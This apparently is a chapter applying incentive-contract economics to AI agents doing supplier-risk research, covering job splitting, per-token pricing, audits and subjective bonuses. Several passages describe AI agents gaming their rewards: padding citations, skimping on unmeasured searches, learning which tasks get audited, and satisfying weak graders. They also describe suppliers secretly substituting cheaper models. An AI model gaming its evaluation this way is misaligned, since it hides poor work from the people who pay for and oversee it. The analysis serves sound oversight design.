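Besides weakening the reward for sourcing, the manager can protect the search for contrary evidence by giving the two tasks to different analysts, so that a strong reward for one cannot draw effort from the other. She can also forbid activities that compete with the work she can't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom used their linear model to study both approaches, again for people who work for pay.

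### One agent for each task

Their model of job design has two identical analysts and many small tasks, which the manager can group into jobs as she likes. An hour on a task is equally productive whichever analyst does the work, and how burdensome an analyst finds the work depends only on his total hours. An analyst is responsible for a task if his pay depends on its measured result. By Proposition 5, the manager should never make two analysts responsible for the same task.

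To see why, suppose two analysts both work on the parts maker's debts and on its competitors, and each earns a bonus on both tasks. The manager then assigns the debts to one analyst and the competitors to the other, with each working the same hours as before. Each task still gets as much attention, and the same bonus rates are enough to motivate it. But each analyst's pay now depends on luck in one measure instead of two, so the manager pays less to compensate them for risk.

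AI agents need no risk premium, so this proof doesn't apply to them directly. It does apply if padding replaces noise, as it can in the linear model. If two AI agents both earn points for each sourced figure, both have a reason to split one figure into three, and the supplier pays for the wasted compute twice. The proposition still allows a second agent to check the first one's work, because checking is a separate task.

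### Separating measurable from unmeasurable work

Proposition 6 concerns which tasks belong together. If the two analysts work different hours, the one who works more should get all the easily measured tasks, and the other should get all the hard ones. The argument has three steps:

- An analyst can move his hours freely between his tasks, so the manager must reward all of them at the same rate, in comparable units. Otherwise he would drop the tasks that pay less.
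- That rate equals the cost to him of his last hour, $C'(T_i)$, where $T_i$ is his total hours. The analyst who works longer therefore has the higher rate.
- The risk premium on a task is $\tfrac12 r\,C'(T_i)^2\,n$, where $n$ is the noise in its measure. Noise is more expensive at a high rate, so the noisy tasks should go to the analyst with the low one.

If both analysts worked equal hours, their rates would be equal and it would make no difference how the tasks were grouped. Proposition 7 shows that equal hours are never best unless all the tasks are equally easy to measure relative to the attention they need. Otherwise, even identical analysts should have different jobs, and the one whose job is harder to measure should have weaker incentives and less work.

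When a task has no measure, splitting the job can help even without risk. Suppose each analyst will do two units of work for a fixed fee, and a total of $T$ units costs him $\tfrac12(T-2)^2$. A unit of work on sourcing is worth 1 to the manager. A unit spent looking for contrary evidence is worth 2, but after two units there is nothing left to find.

| Arrangement | Sourcing | Contrary evidence | Benefit | Cost | Surplus |
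|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both analysts do both tasks for a fixed fee | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Both do both tasks, with a reward of 1 for sourcing | 6 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| One does sourcing with a reward of 1, the other seeks contrary evidence for a fixed fee | 3 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| The manager chooses all effort herself | 4 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

If the same analyst does both the sourcing and the search for contrary evidence, rewarding the sourcing makes the analyst stop searching. If the manager gives the search to a different analyst, she can reward sourcing and get more of it without losing the search.

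Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely a principal can group tasks. A factory can't hire one worker for speed and another for care when both are part of the same hand movement, and a worker on piece rates may always be able to sacrifice care for speed. The model also leaves out tasks that help each other, such as checking the debts and finding the lawsuit in the same annual report. If the manager splits the job, a second analyst has to open that report too, or nobody reads the note about the lawsuit.

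### When to forbid other activities

A principal can encourage a task by rewarding it or by removing whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom study the second method with an agent who can do personal business during working hours. An hour of his main work is worth $p$ to the principal, who rewards its measured result at rate $\alpha$. She can ban a personal activity or allow it, but can't limit how long he spends on it. If she allows it, he continues until another hour of it is worth only $\alpha$ to him, and all of that time comes out of his main work. She should allow it if its total value to him exceeds the value of the work she loses, because he will then accept a correspondingly lower fee.

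Suppose the analyst writes a newsletter in office hours. Spending $t$ hours on it is worth $1.5t-0.25t^2$ to him, and an hour of his main work is worth 1 to the manager. If the reward for the main work is 0.8 an hour, he writes for 1.4 hours and gains 1.61. This exceeds the 1.4 of main work lost, so she should allow the newsletter. If the reward is 0.2, he writes for 2.6 hours and gains 2.21, which is less than the 2.6 lost, so she should ban it. Proposition 3 generalises this: the higher the reward for the main job, the more personal activities the principal should allow. The principal may do better to ban the activity that is worth more per hour than another if the agent would spend too long on it.

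Proposition 4 adds the choice of the reward itself. The best rate is

$$\alpha=\frac{p}{1+r\sigma^2/(dt/d\alpha)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measure and $dt/d\alpha$ is how strongly the agent's work responds to the reward. More noise lowers the rate, and a lower rate calls for more bans. Freedom should therefore rise with measurability. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect a salesperson on commission to have more freedom during the day than an official on a fixed salary, and they see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

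In the model, the main reason to allow side activities is that a worker who enjoys them will accept lower pay. An AI agent's supplier won't lower its price for letting the agent do them, so the manager can ban whatever doesn't help with the report. The AI equivalent of personal business is work that training has made attractive, such as collecting extra figures or polishing tables. Software can also limit the time spent on an activity, where an office could only ban it. In the newsletter example, a limit of one hour would be better than a ban at either rate.

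However, the personal business in the model harms the principal only by taking up time. An AI agent with an email account could send the parts maker a message that reveals the manufacturer's plans, and measuring its sourcing work perfectly would not make this less likely. Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as sending an external email. The manager should restrict such actions even when she can measure the agent's main work perfectly.

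### Two jobs for AI agents

For the supplier report, the theory suggests splitting the work into a data-gathering job and a judgement job. The first agent collects the parts maker's accounts and delivery records and ties each figure to a document. A program can check most of this work, so the supplier can reward it strongly. The second agent decides what matters, searches for contrary evidence and writes the recommendation. It has no numerical target, such as a set number of risks to find. Tomašev and colleagues would keep dividing a task until someone can verify every piece, but the recommendation is hard to divide that way. Proposition 6 suggests putting the part that is still hard to verify in a separate job.

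The search for contrary evidence belongs in the judgement job. If the data-gathering agent also had to report anything worrying it found, it would have an unmeasured duty alongside a strong reward for its measured work, which is the combination the split should prevent.

The judgement agent should have the tighter limits, since its work is harder to check. It can do without tools for drawing charts or contacting anyone, but removing its ability to search court records and read original documents would damage the work the limits are meant to protect. The theory's advice that the agent with the vaguer job should work less doesn't carry over, because it depends on having to pay people more for longer hours, whereas the supplier can assign the judgement agent a larger computing budget. Separate budgets are probably the most reliable benefit of the split, because the other agent's work on balance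 sheets can no longer use up the judgement agent's reading limit.

### Copies of one model

In practice, both agents are often copies of one model with different prompts. If the supplier trained that model heavily on citations, the training affects both copies, even if the supplier gives the judgement agent no target.

Prompts do have some effect. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) model a designer who uses prompts to give copies of one model different reward functions, then combines the outputs. Because the prompts can refer only to broad features, no single prompt can produce certain mixtures of qualities. Combining outputs can produce some of these mixtures, for example by merging reference lists on different topics. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan identify three ways this can work, prove that combining adds nothing if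 none of them is present, and illustrate all three with OpenAI models on a small task of compiling references.

This supports prompting one copy to make the case for the parts maker and another to make the case against it. But the theoretical model assumes that each copy maximises the reward in its prompt, and the manager needs to know whether a prompt can override a habit from training. The supplier could use the planted lawsuits to test this, comparing one agent, two copies with separate prompts, and two models trained on different rewards, all with the same total budget. If only the separately trained models find more lawsuits than the single agent, the prompts haven't given the two copies different incentives.

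Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. In the first of its four data sets, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. At those correlations, averaging two equally accurate answers with no overall bias reduces the variance of the error by about 5 percent if they come from the same model and about 20 percent if they come from different models.

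Using another developer's model for the judgement job therefore helps only partly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Those models are no longer current, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more similar errors, so newer ones may well be no more independent. None of these studies measured effort or incentives, but they suggest that if the first agent overlooks a certain kind of document, the second may not catch the omission.

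### What gets lost at a handover

Splitting a job also creates the extra work of telling the next agent what it needs to know. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that whatever a sub-agent has read is private information unless the sub-agent passes it on.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this loss against a benefit of splitting that has nothing to do with incentives, namely that models make more mistakes as their working text gets longer. In the simplest version of their model, a new agent takes over after every step of a job with $L$ steps. Each step adds $k$ tokens (pieces of text), each token raises the failure rate by $\lambda$, and each handover loses $h$ and adds a note of $s$ tokens. (The failure rate and the loss are on a logarithmic scale.) Splitting wins when

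$$L>\frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

With their illustrative values, that means 22 steps or more. They also ran an experiment in which a small open model kept a running balance through 20, 50 or 100 transactions. Agents that handed over every five transactions did better than a single agent at all three lengths. But the researchers could list what each note had to contain, such as the balance and any open holds, and a program could check the result. Nobody can list in advance everything a note about the parts maker should contain.

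Handovers have gone wrong in many other systems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports a study by Cemri and colleagues that tested seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and found that the frameworks often did little better than a single agent. About 37 percent of the failures came from agents working at cross purposes or not passing on information. *AgentAsk* (2025) classified 824 handover errors and found that 29 percent were gaps in the data and 37 percent were corrupted content. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found that two agents that each held part of the information did worse than one agent could do alone, and it attributes the loss to their conversation rather than a lack of ability.

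Summaries can also lose some kinds of content more than others. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested handovers in 36 scenarios and found that summaries tended to keep the facts an agent needed for its task but drop the limits on sharing them. A warning that some accounts were unaudited could plausibly be lost in the same way, though the experiment was about privacy.

The usual remedy is a form with fixed fields. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends such forms because a program can check that they are complete. A field for pending lawsuits would at least force the first agent to write something. But the program can't check whether "none found" is true. *Facts Without Rules* tested wrong entries in a field that listed who could see the information, and leaks returned to the level seen without the field. Letting the judgement agent read the original documents is safer,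 though it gives up some of the savings from splitting.

### Do unchecked interactions grow with the square of the number of tools?

Wang and Huang offer another reason to limit an agent's tools. They assume that an agent with $T$ tools has at least $T+aT(T-1)/2$ qualities to check, one for each tool and one for each interacting pair, where $a$ is the fraction of pairs that interact. Connecting a new tool takes a fixed amount of engineering, but testing it with every existing tool takes longer as the number of tools grows. The budget needed to check every quality therefore grows with the square of the number of tools.

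This follows only if $a$ stays constant as the number of tools grows. Wang and Huang defend this by saying that if no tools interacted, an agent would gain nothing from having several. That rules out $a=0$, but $a$ could still shrink. If each tool interacts with four others, 20 tools have 60 qualities to check and 100 tools have 300, so a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools can cover them. If half of all pairs interact, there are 115 qualities to check with 20 tools and 2,575 with 100. A research agent's tools seem closer to the first pattern, since its search engine feeds its page reader but its currency converter has little to do with its calendar.

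Wang and Huang also assume that each quality needs a separate check with some minimum cost. But comparing one figure in the finished report with its source tests the search, the download and the currency conversion together. They concede that the number of qualities depends on how the analyst divides them, and that effort on a checked quality can improve an unchecked one. They suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring whether the unchecked parts of its work get worse, but leave this to later work.

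Even if they are right, dividing the tools between agents helps less than it appears to. One agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools, while four agents with five tools each have only 40 pairs within the same agent. But two tools interact when the output of one goes into the other, which can also happen between agents. The split then moves the interaction into a handover, where it may be harder to check. Removing a tool, such as email, eliminates both its interactions and the need to check how the agent uses it.

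## Paying by result and deciding how much to check

However the manager divides the work, she still has to agree on a price with the supplier and decide how closely to check the report. AI companies commonly charge by the token, so a customer pays for the amount of text a system handles, which has little to do with whether the report is good.

### What a price per token rewards

A supplier that earns a margin on every token gains from a longer report. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways a dishonest supplier could secretly lengthen its answers. All five raised the bill substantially and left the answers about as useful as before. A customer can test for this because each further attempt to lengthen an answer adds less. If she adds an instruction that normally makes answers longer and it has little effect, the supplier may already have done something similar. The experiments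 show only that suppliers could cheat this way.

Customers cannot be sure of even the number of tokens in a finished text, because a model can split the same words in several ways and customers see only the words. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a supplier bills for seven tokens instead of four, and proposes a trusted auditor with access to the model's probabilities for each next token. Charging by the character would prevent this kind of overbilling, but *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that it would still reward wordiness.

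The more serious problem for the manager is that a price per token gives the supplier no reason to use the model she is paying for. Suppose she pays $2 for a report that costs the supplier $1.50 to produce with its best model and 30 cents with a small one. If the supplier secretly uses the small one, its profit rises from 50 cents to $1.70. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, describe this as moral hazard, the economist's term for hidden action at the other party's expense. The supplier could send only some requests to the small model, and the manager would attribute any weak answers to the randomness of language models.

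A fixed price per report would remove the supplier's reward for length but would reward skimping on searches. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes a similar saving from design changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that made it more sparing with the work it puts into each task. Fixed prices are also hard to set. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents' token use is so variable and hard to predict that charging for usage will probably remain the most practical option for now.

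Paying for results avoids these problems if someone can measure them. A company that sells a customer service agent could charge for each question the agent resolves, but the contract then has to specify whether a question counts as resolved when the customer gives up.

### Sharing the result

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, work out how large the supplier's share of a measured result should be. Suppose the manager can score a report from 0 to 100, every point is worth the same to her, and she pays the supplier a share $\alpha$ of that value. The supplier decides how many tokens $x$ to spend, at a cost of $c$ each in the same units. Quality rises quickly at first and then levels off:

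$$q(x)=M\left(1-e^{-kx}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the best the model can do, and $k$ is how fast it gets there. The supplier's profit is $\alpha q(x)-cx$, so it keeps adding tokens until another one earns no more than it costs, which happens when $\alpha Mke^{-kx}=c$. Solving for $x$ gives

$$x^*=\frac1k\ln\frac{\alpha}{\tau},\qquad \tau=\frac{c}{Mk}$$

The first token adds quality at the rate $Mk$ and costs $c$, so $\tau$ is the smallest share at which the supplier will do any work. With $x^*$ tokens, quality is $M(1-\tau/\alpha)$, and the manager keeps

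$$V=(1-\alpha)\,M\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\alpha}\right)$$

A larger share buys her better work but leaves her less of its value. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best share of $\sqrt\tau$, at which she keeps $M(1-\sqrt\tau)^2$. If $\tau$ is 0.09 and $M$ is 100, the best share is 0.3:

| Supplier's share | Quality | Manager keeps | Supplier's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
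| 0.3 | 70 | 49.0 | 10.2 | 59.2 |
| 0.6 | 85 | 34.0 | 33.9 | 67.9 |
| 1 | 91 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

Total surplus is largest when the supplier keeps everything, as in the linear model with an agent who doesn't mind risk. In that model, a fixed payment could then divide the gain. The supplier here would have to pay the manager a fee for the right to write her report, which is unrealistic. Without that fee, the share has to divide the gain as well as motivate the work, and about 15 percent of the possible surplus is lost.

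The share also affects which model the supplier uses. Its profit from a model is $M[\alpha-\tau-\tau\ln(\alpha/\tau)]$. Suppose it can choose between a large model with a ceiling of 90 and a threshold of 0.09, and a small one with a ceiling of 60 and a threshold of 0.04. If the manager assumes the supplier will use the large model, she offers 0.3 and expects to keep 44.1. But at that share, the supplier makes 10.8 with the small model and 9.1 with the large one, so it uses the small one and she keeps 36.4. It uses the large model only if its share is at least about 0.42. She should pay that much, because she then keeps 41.2, while the most she can keep with the small model is 38.4.

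Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curves to six small open models on two sets of questions with known answers. They added a start-up cost because a model may spend hundreds of tokens before it can answer anything. This cost makes the supplier slower to switch to an expensive model. The curves fitted closely. They then had a learning algorithm play the supplier for 2,000 rounds, choosing a model and a token budget each time. With two Llama models on mathematics questions, the algorithm switched models at a share of 0.41, where the theory predicted 0.37. Most of the other predictions were within about 15 percent. A second algorithm, playing the principal, settled near the predicted best share.

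These tests show that simple learners can find the optimum without knowing the formula, but they are much weaker evidence about real suppliers. The researchers picked the large models' token costs mostly so that a switch would occur, and gave the first algorithm inputs that matched the shape of the profit formula. When they had language models play the supplier instead, the models chose the larger option more often as the share rose, but used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

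### Paying for a judged score

The supplier report has no answer key, so the manager would have to base payment on someone's judgement of it. In the contracts that Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen propose, an automated evaluator scores the text and the payment depends on the score. The customer knows how often each model earns each score, but not what the models cost to run.

The researchers prove that the best contract of this kind is a scaled-up statistical test for telling the best model's work from a weaker model's. If the aim is to keep the largest possible payment low, that payment is

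$$\frac{b}{1-(FP+FN)}$$

where $b$ is the most the supplier could save by using a weaker model, $FP$ is the chance that a weaker model earns the payment anyway, and $FN$ is the chance that the best model misses it. Suppose the saving is $1, the best model passes 90 percent of the time and the weaker one 60 percent. The customer has to pay $1/(1-0.6-0.1)$, or $3.33, for each pass. If the weaker model passes 80 percent of the time, she has to pay $10.

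The price therefore depends on the gap between the models rather than on the difficulty of the work. With three models from Meta's Llama family, the contract was more expensive on the easier of two programming benchmarks because the models' pass rates were closer together there. A high price should make the manager suspicious of the test. Either the cheap model is good enough for her purposes, or the test doesn't measure the ability she wanted the expensive one for.

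Not knowing the supplier's costs raised the expected payment by about 15 percent on the programming benchmarks and on a set of conversations that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. The models date from 2023, so the percentages may not hold today. On the conversations, the contract with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the lowest score, a base price for most answers and a bonus for the highest score. A manager could easily explain such a contract to a supplier. Higher pay can compensate for random errors by the AI grader, but not for a consistent tendency to overrate confident prose, because then the supplier earns more by writing confidently.

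### Audits that deter and audits that filter

All these contracts require scoring the work, which costs money. In Sreenivas and Larson's model, a fixed cost of checking doesn't change the best share, but the deal isn't worth making if that cost exceeds what the manager would otherwise keep (49 in the example). When checking a report properly takes days, it makes sense to check only some reports, or only some claims.

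The economist Robert Townsend laid the groundwork in 1979 with a model of costly verification, in which an investor can't see how well a business has done unless he pays for an audit. If he has to follow a fixed rule about when to audit, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The owner owes a set sum, and the investor audits only when the owner says he can't pay. An owner who pays in full has no reason to lie about his profits, since he owes the same amount whatever they are.

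For the supplier report, this suggests auditing the claims that an agent could save work by making falsely. "No significant litigation found" is one, because an agent can write it without searching. A report that describes a lawsuit and cites the court file needs less checking on that point.

Audits can also be random. Suppose the supplier saves 20 by skimping on a report and loses 100 if an audit catches it. With an audit rate of $p$, its expected loss is $100p$, so it gains from skimping when $p$ is below 20 percent and loses when $p$ is above it. In general, an audit deters if

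$$p\,L>g$$

where $L$ is the loss when caught and $g$ is the gain from skimping. A larger penalty allows fewer audits. If the only penalty is the refund of a fee of 40, the manager has to audit more than half the reports.

If the agent loses nothing when caught, $L$ is zero and no audit rate deters it. Auditing then only removes the flawed reports it finds. Suppose 30 of every 100 reports are flawed, and the manager audits 20 of the 100 at random. She catches about 6 flawed reports, and the other 24 go into use. Deterrence would also have improved the 80 reports she didn't audit.

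For AI work, the effect of an audit depends on who bears the loss and when:

- **An audit after delivery filters the agent's work.** Its next report will be much like its last.
- **The same audit can deter the supplier** if the contract includes a penalty. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026), for example, studies contracts that combine payment for outcomes with liability for defects. This works best against choices the supplier can change at once, such as using a cheaper model or a smaller search budget. If the fault is a habit of the model, the supplier has to retrain it or replace it.
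- **An audit during training changes the agent itself.** Suppose that skimping on the search for contrary evidence leaves more time for sourcing and so raises the score by 20, while an audit that detects it deducts 100. Above an audit rate of 20 percent, skimping lowers the average score, and training makes it less common. The agent doesn't need to know that audits exist.
- **An audit after delivery can also feed into later training.** It then filters today's reports and improves a future version, provided that the manager passes on her findings and the supplier uses them.

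The arithmetic for training assumes enough audits for the algorithm to learn from. A penalty of 2,500 with a 1 percent audit rate has the same average effect as a penalty of 100 with a 25 percent rate, but at 1 percent, 99 percent of practice reports would go unaudited, and training on those would reinforce skimping. The agent might also learn to recognise which practice tasks lead to audits, or to skimp in ways the auditor overlooks, much as models trained with a weak grader learned to satisfy that grader.

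The manager could also tell the agent that she audits some reports. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews research suggesting that language models respond to contracts and to whether others can observe what they do. A warning may therefore make the agent more careful even though it has nothing to lose. But the effect would come from what the agent learned about audits in training, so we have no reason to expect a threatened penalty of 1,000 to work ten times as well as one of 100.

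### When to buy a second evaluation

The manager can use a cheap first evaluation to decide which reports should get an expensive second one, instead of choosing them at random. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that specify when the customer pays for the second evaluation and what the supplier earns after each result.

They first tried this on 805 questions with three OpenAI models, the best of which was GPT-4o. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The expensive one compared the answer with a reference answer, at the cost of having a person do it. An answer that won the comparison was worth $2 to the customer. Under the best contract, the customer compared only the short answers, paying 47 cents for each win, and paid 3 cents for each long answer. This was enough to make the supplier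 use GPT-4o, and it left the customer with an average of $1.00 per answer, 14 percent more than the best contract that didn't adapt.

Under this contract, longer answers count against the supplier because the cheaper GPT-4o mini wrote longer answers than GPT-4o. A price per token would have paid more for those longer answers. But the supplier in this theoretical model can choose only which language model to use. A real supplier could also tell the cheaper one to be brief, and short answers would then no longer be evidence that the better one was used.

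The second case used data on software bugs, where each check is a test that the repaired program passes or fails. The customer runs two tests and can then pay for eight more. When tests are cheap, the customer orders the extra ones under the best contract only if both initial tests pass. When tests cost more, the customer orders them only if both fail, probably because a good model seldom fails both, which keeps the bill small. When tests cost more still, the customer never orders them. When the researchers varied the number of tests, the best combination was 3 initial tests followed by 17 extra ones.

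Software tests are convenient because one test can reveal something that another missed. Two AI graders who read the same ten pages are likely to share mistakes, so a second grader adds less than a second test. The first look may also reveal nothing. In one of the paper's examples, good work is worth 2 and costs the supplier 1, but the customer can distinguish it from worthless work only through an inspection that costs another 1. She ends up with nothing, although the work itself would create a surplus of 1. The search for contrary evidence may be similar, since the manager can't tell from the report whether the search took place.

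A customer can spend less on checking by inspecting at random, but in theory this leaves her with no best contract. She can always halve the rate of inspection and double what she pays after a good result, which keeps the supplier's incentive the same and halves the inspection bill. If she keeps doing this, she ends up promising an enormous sum with a tiny probability. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues consider two restrictions that rule this out. In one, an inspection can only reduce the payment, as when it uncovers a security flaw. In the other, the customer can't commit to inspecting at a particular rate.

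The second restriction describes a difficulty for the manager. If her audits deter all skimping, she finds nothing and is tempted to stop. Suppose an audit costs her 5 and catching a skimped report saves her 50. Unless she has committed to auditing in advance, she will continue only as long as she expects the supplier to skimp on at least one report in ten. A standing contract with an outside auditor would help, because she would no longer be the one deciding whether to audit.

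### People who delegate and then under-check

The manager is also an employee. If the parts maker fails, the manufacturer bears most of the loss, but she is the one who spends hours checking the report. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker in this position. She can do a task by hand, or give it to an AI system and choose how much effort to put into checking the result. When she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Her employer has more at stake in the task's success than she does and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

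In the paper's illustrative example, she succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand, and the AI system succeeds 65 percent of the time. Take a worker for whom the task by hand costs 1.35 units of effort, and measure her skill at checking on a scale from 0 to 1. From the paper's formulas, one can work out what she does on either side of a skill level of 0.204:

| | Just below 0.204 | Just above 0.204 |
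|---|---|---|
| What she does | Works by hand | Delegates and checks lightly |
| Share of AI errors caught | Not applicable | 12% |
| Chance of success | 75% | 68% |
| Her total effort | 1.35 | 0.41 |
| Value to her | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| Value to her employer | 7.1 | 5.6 |

The worker is equally well off either way, because the effort she saves makes up for the additional failures. Her employer loses about a fifth of the value of her work. The change is abrupt because each task she delegates brings her the same net gain or loss, so she delegates nothing if that amount is slightly negative and everything if it is slightly positive. Huang and colleagues show that the change is more gradual if each additional task is more troublesome to delegate than the last, though workers may still delegate too much.

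A better AI system can lower a worker's success rate. For example, a faster worker who is very poor at checking works by hand when the system's success rate is 65 percent, and she succeeds 75 percent of the time. If the system's success rate rises to 70 percent, she delegates everything without checking, and her own success rate falls to 70 percent.

Employers can also reward checking directly if they can observe it. In the paper's example, a modest reward narrows the range of workers whose quality suffers from access to AI. The worker just above the threshold would check nearly twice as much and succeed 71 percent of the time, which is still less often than by hand. But the reward also makes delegation more attractive, and for workers of her speed the threshold falls from 0.204 to about 0.163. Workers between the two thresholds stop working by hand, and their success rate drops from 75 percent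 to between 68 and 71 percent. An employer who wants to reward checking should therefore first find out who would do the job well by hand without the reward.

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's parameters from records of radiologists reading X-rays. Working alone, one clinician matched the experts' full diagnosis in 44.7 percent of 38 cases, and the AI system matched it in 36.8 percent. With AI, the clinician matched it in 39.5 percent and took about a third less time. The model describes this pattern of lower accuracy in less time, but the clinician's two results differ by only two cases. The fitted model also predicts that this clinician would choose to work without AI. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of their theory, not a test of it.

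The manufacturer should therefore set the audit rate itself and treat checking as part of the job. If it leaves that decision to whoever receives the report, it should expect less checking than it would choose.

### Qualities that an inspection cannot reveal

The calculations so far assume that an audit always detects skimping. If it does so only with probability $\delta$, the condition becomes $p\,\delta L>g$. With a gain of 20 and a loss of 100, if an audit detects skimping half the time, the manager has to audit more than 40 percent of all reports to deter it. If an audit detects skimping one time in ten, the supplier gains from skimping even when the manager audits every report, because the expected loss is only 10.

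This favours a few deep audits over many shallow ones. Suppose that checking a report's citations costs 10 and exposes a missing search for contrary evidence one time in ten, while having someone repeat the research costs 100 and always exposes it. Checking the citations in every report costs 10 per report but doesn't deter the agent from skipping the search. Repeating the research for a random quarter of the reports does deter it, at an average cost of 25 per report. A record of the agent's searches would make the deep audit cheaper, though the auditor would still have to read some of the court records herself.

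Paying by result has the same limit. If the manager's score covers sourcing but not contrary evidence, paying a share of the result strongly rewards only sourcing.

Even the most thorough audit can't establish whether the recommendation is right. A second researcher can confirm that the agent found the lawsuit and described it fairly, but not that the parts maker will survive it.

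## Rewarding quality that can be seen but not proved

Scores and audits do little to encourage relevance and clarity, which the manager can see but not prove. She can still reward these qualities by promising the supplier a bonus whenever she finds a report useful. Economists call this *subjective evaluation*, and many employers rely on it. Investment banks, for example, can easily count the fees a banker brings in, but they also put a lot of work into judging the quality of his deals and how well he trains junior colleagues.

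*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes firms that paid on formal measures alone. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. At H.J. Heinz, division managers got a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them. A boss who judged their work as a whole could have refused to reward either trick.

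A manager who promises a subjective bonus can later deny that good work was good. She already has the report when she decides, and calling it mediocre saves her money. A supplier that expects this will put no extra work into relevance or clarity.

### How large a bonus is credible

Baker and colleagues worked out how large a bonus a principal can credibly promise an agent. In each period of their model, the agent chooses $a$, the probability that his work is good. Good work is worth 1 to the principal, and his effort costs him $\gamma a^2$. Both see whether the work was good, but a court cannot. If he trusts her to pay a bonus $b$ for good work, he chooses $a=b/(2\gamma)$. A bonus of 1 would give him the full value of his work and lead him to choose the ideal effort.

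When the work is good, she can pay the bonus or keep the money. If she keeps it, he never believes such a promise again, though he will still work under a formal contract that a court can enforce. Let $V$ be her expected profit per period while he trusts her, after all payments, and let $V_F$ be her profit under the best formal contract alone. Breaking her word saves her $b$ today and costs her $V-V_F$ in every later period. At an interest rate of $r$, receiving 1 in every later period is worth $1/r$ today, so she keeps her word only if

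$$b\le\frac{V-V_F}{r}$$

Suppose the relationship is worth 10 a period to the manager, the best formal contract is worth 4, and the interest rate is 10 percent. If she breaks a promise to pay a bonus, she loses 6 a period, which is worth 60 today. The supplier can therefore believe a promise of up to 60. If good work requires a bonus of 80, she can't get good work by promising one, even if she sincerely intends to pay.

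The formula also covers a relationship that may end. If it ends with probability $q$ after each period and the ordinary interest rate is $s$, then $r$ becomes $(s+q)/(1-q)$. In the example, a 20 percent chance of ending raises $r$ from 10 to 37.5 percent and cuts the largest credible bonus from 60 to 16.

A known final period is worse than an uncertain one. The manager will not keep her promise to pay in the last period, so the supplier makes no extra effort then. The manager therefore has nothing to lose by breaking her promise in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

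### When better checks destroy the bonus

Suppose better checking tools raise the value of the formal contract from 4 to 9, while the relationship is still worth 10. If the manager breaks her word and has to rely on the formal contract, she now loses only 1 a period, so the largest bonus she can credibly promise drops from 60 to 10.

This can leave her worse off overall. In the model, the quality of a formal measure depends on $v$, the variance in how strongly it responds to the agent's work from one job to the next. A perfect measure has $v=0$. If the measure hardly responds in half of all jobs and responds twice as much as it should in the other half, $v$ is about 1. The best formal bonus is $(1-b)/(1+v)$, which fills part of the gap that the informal bonus $b$ leaves. If the formal contract is profitable by itself, the largest credible informal bonus is

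$$b=2-4\gamma r\,\frac{1+v}{v}$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. One can use the paper's formulas, with the values behind one of its own illustrations ($\gamma=3$, an interest rate of 8 percent and an outside wage of 0.02), to calculate the manager's profit. In the table, good work is worth 100 instead of 1:

| Variance $v$ of the formal measure | Formal bonus | Informal bonus | Manager's profit per period |
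|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0 | 69 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 73 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 7 | 72 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 15 | 56 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 46 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 0 (perfect) | 100 | 0 | 6.3 |

With a measure of middling quality, the manager earns half of what she would earn with no measure. She can't avoid the loss by ignoring the measure, because she could still fall back on it after breaking her promise to pay an informal bonus. Only a nearly perfect measure makes up for the loss of that bonus.

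The top rows of the table show the opposite case, in which formal and informal rewards reinforce each other. When $v$ is above about 3.2, the formal contract loses money by itself. A manager who breaks her word then ends the relationship and has no profitable alternative, so the limit on the bonus is $V/r$. Anything that makes the relationship more valuable raises that limit. If a program that checks links raises the relationship's value from 6 to 8 a period, the largest credible bonus rises from 60 to 80, provided that a report bought on working links alone would still not be worth its price. Baker and colleagues also find cases where neither kind of reward works alone but a combination of the two does.

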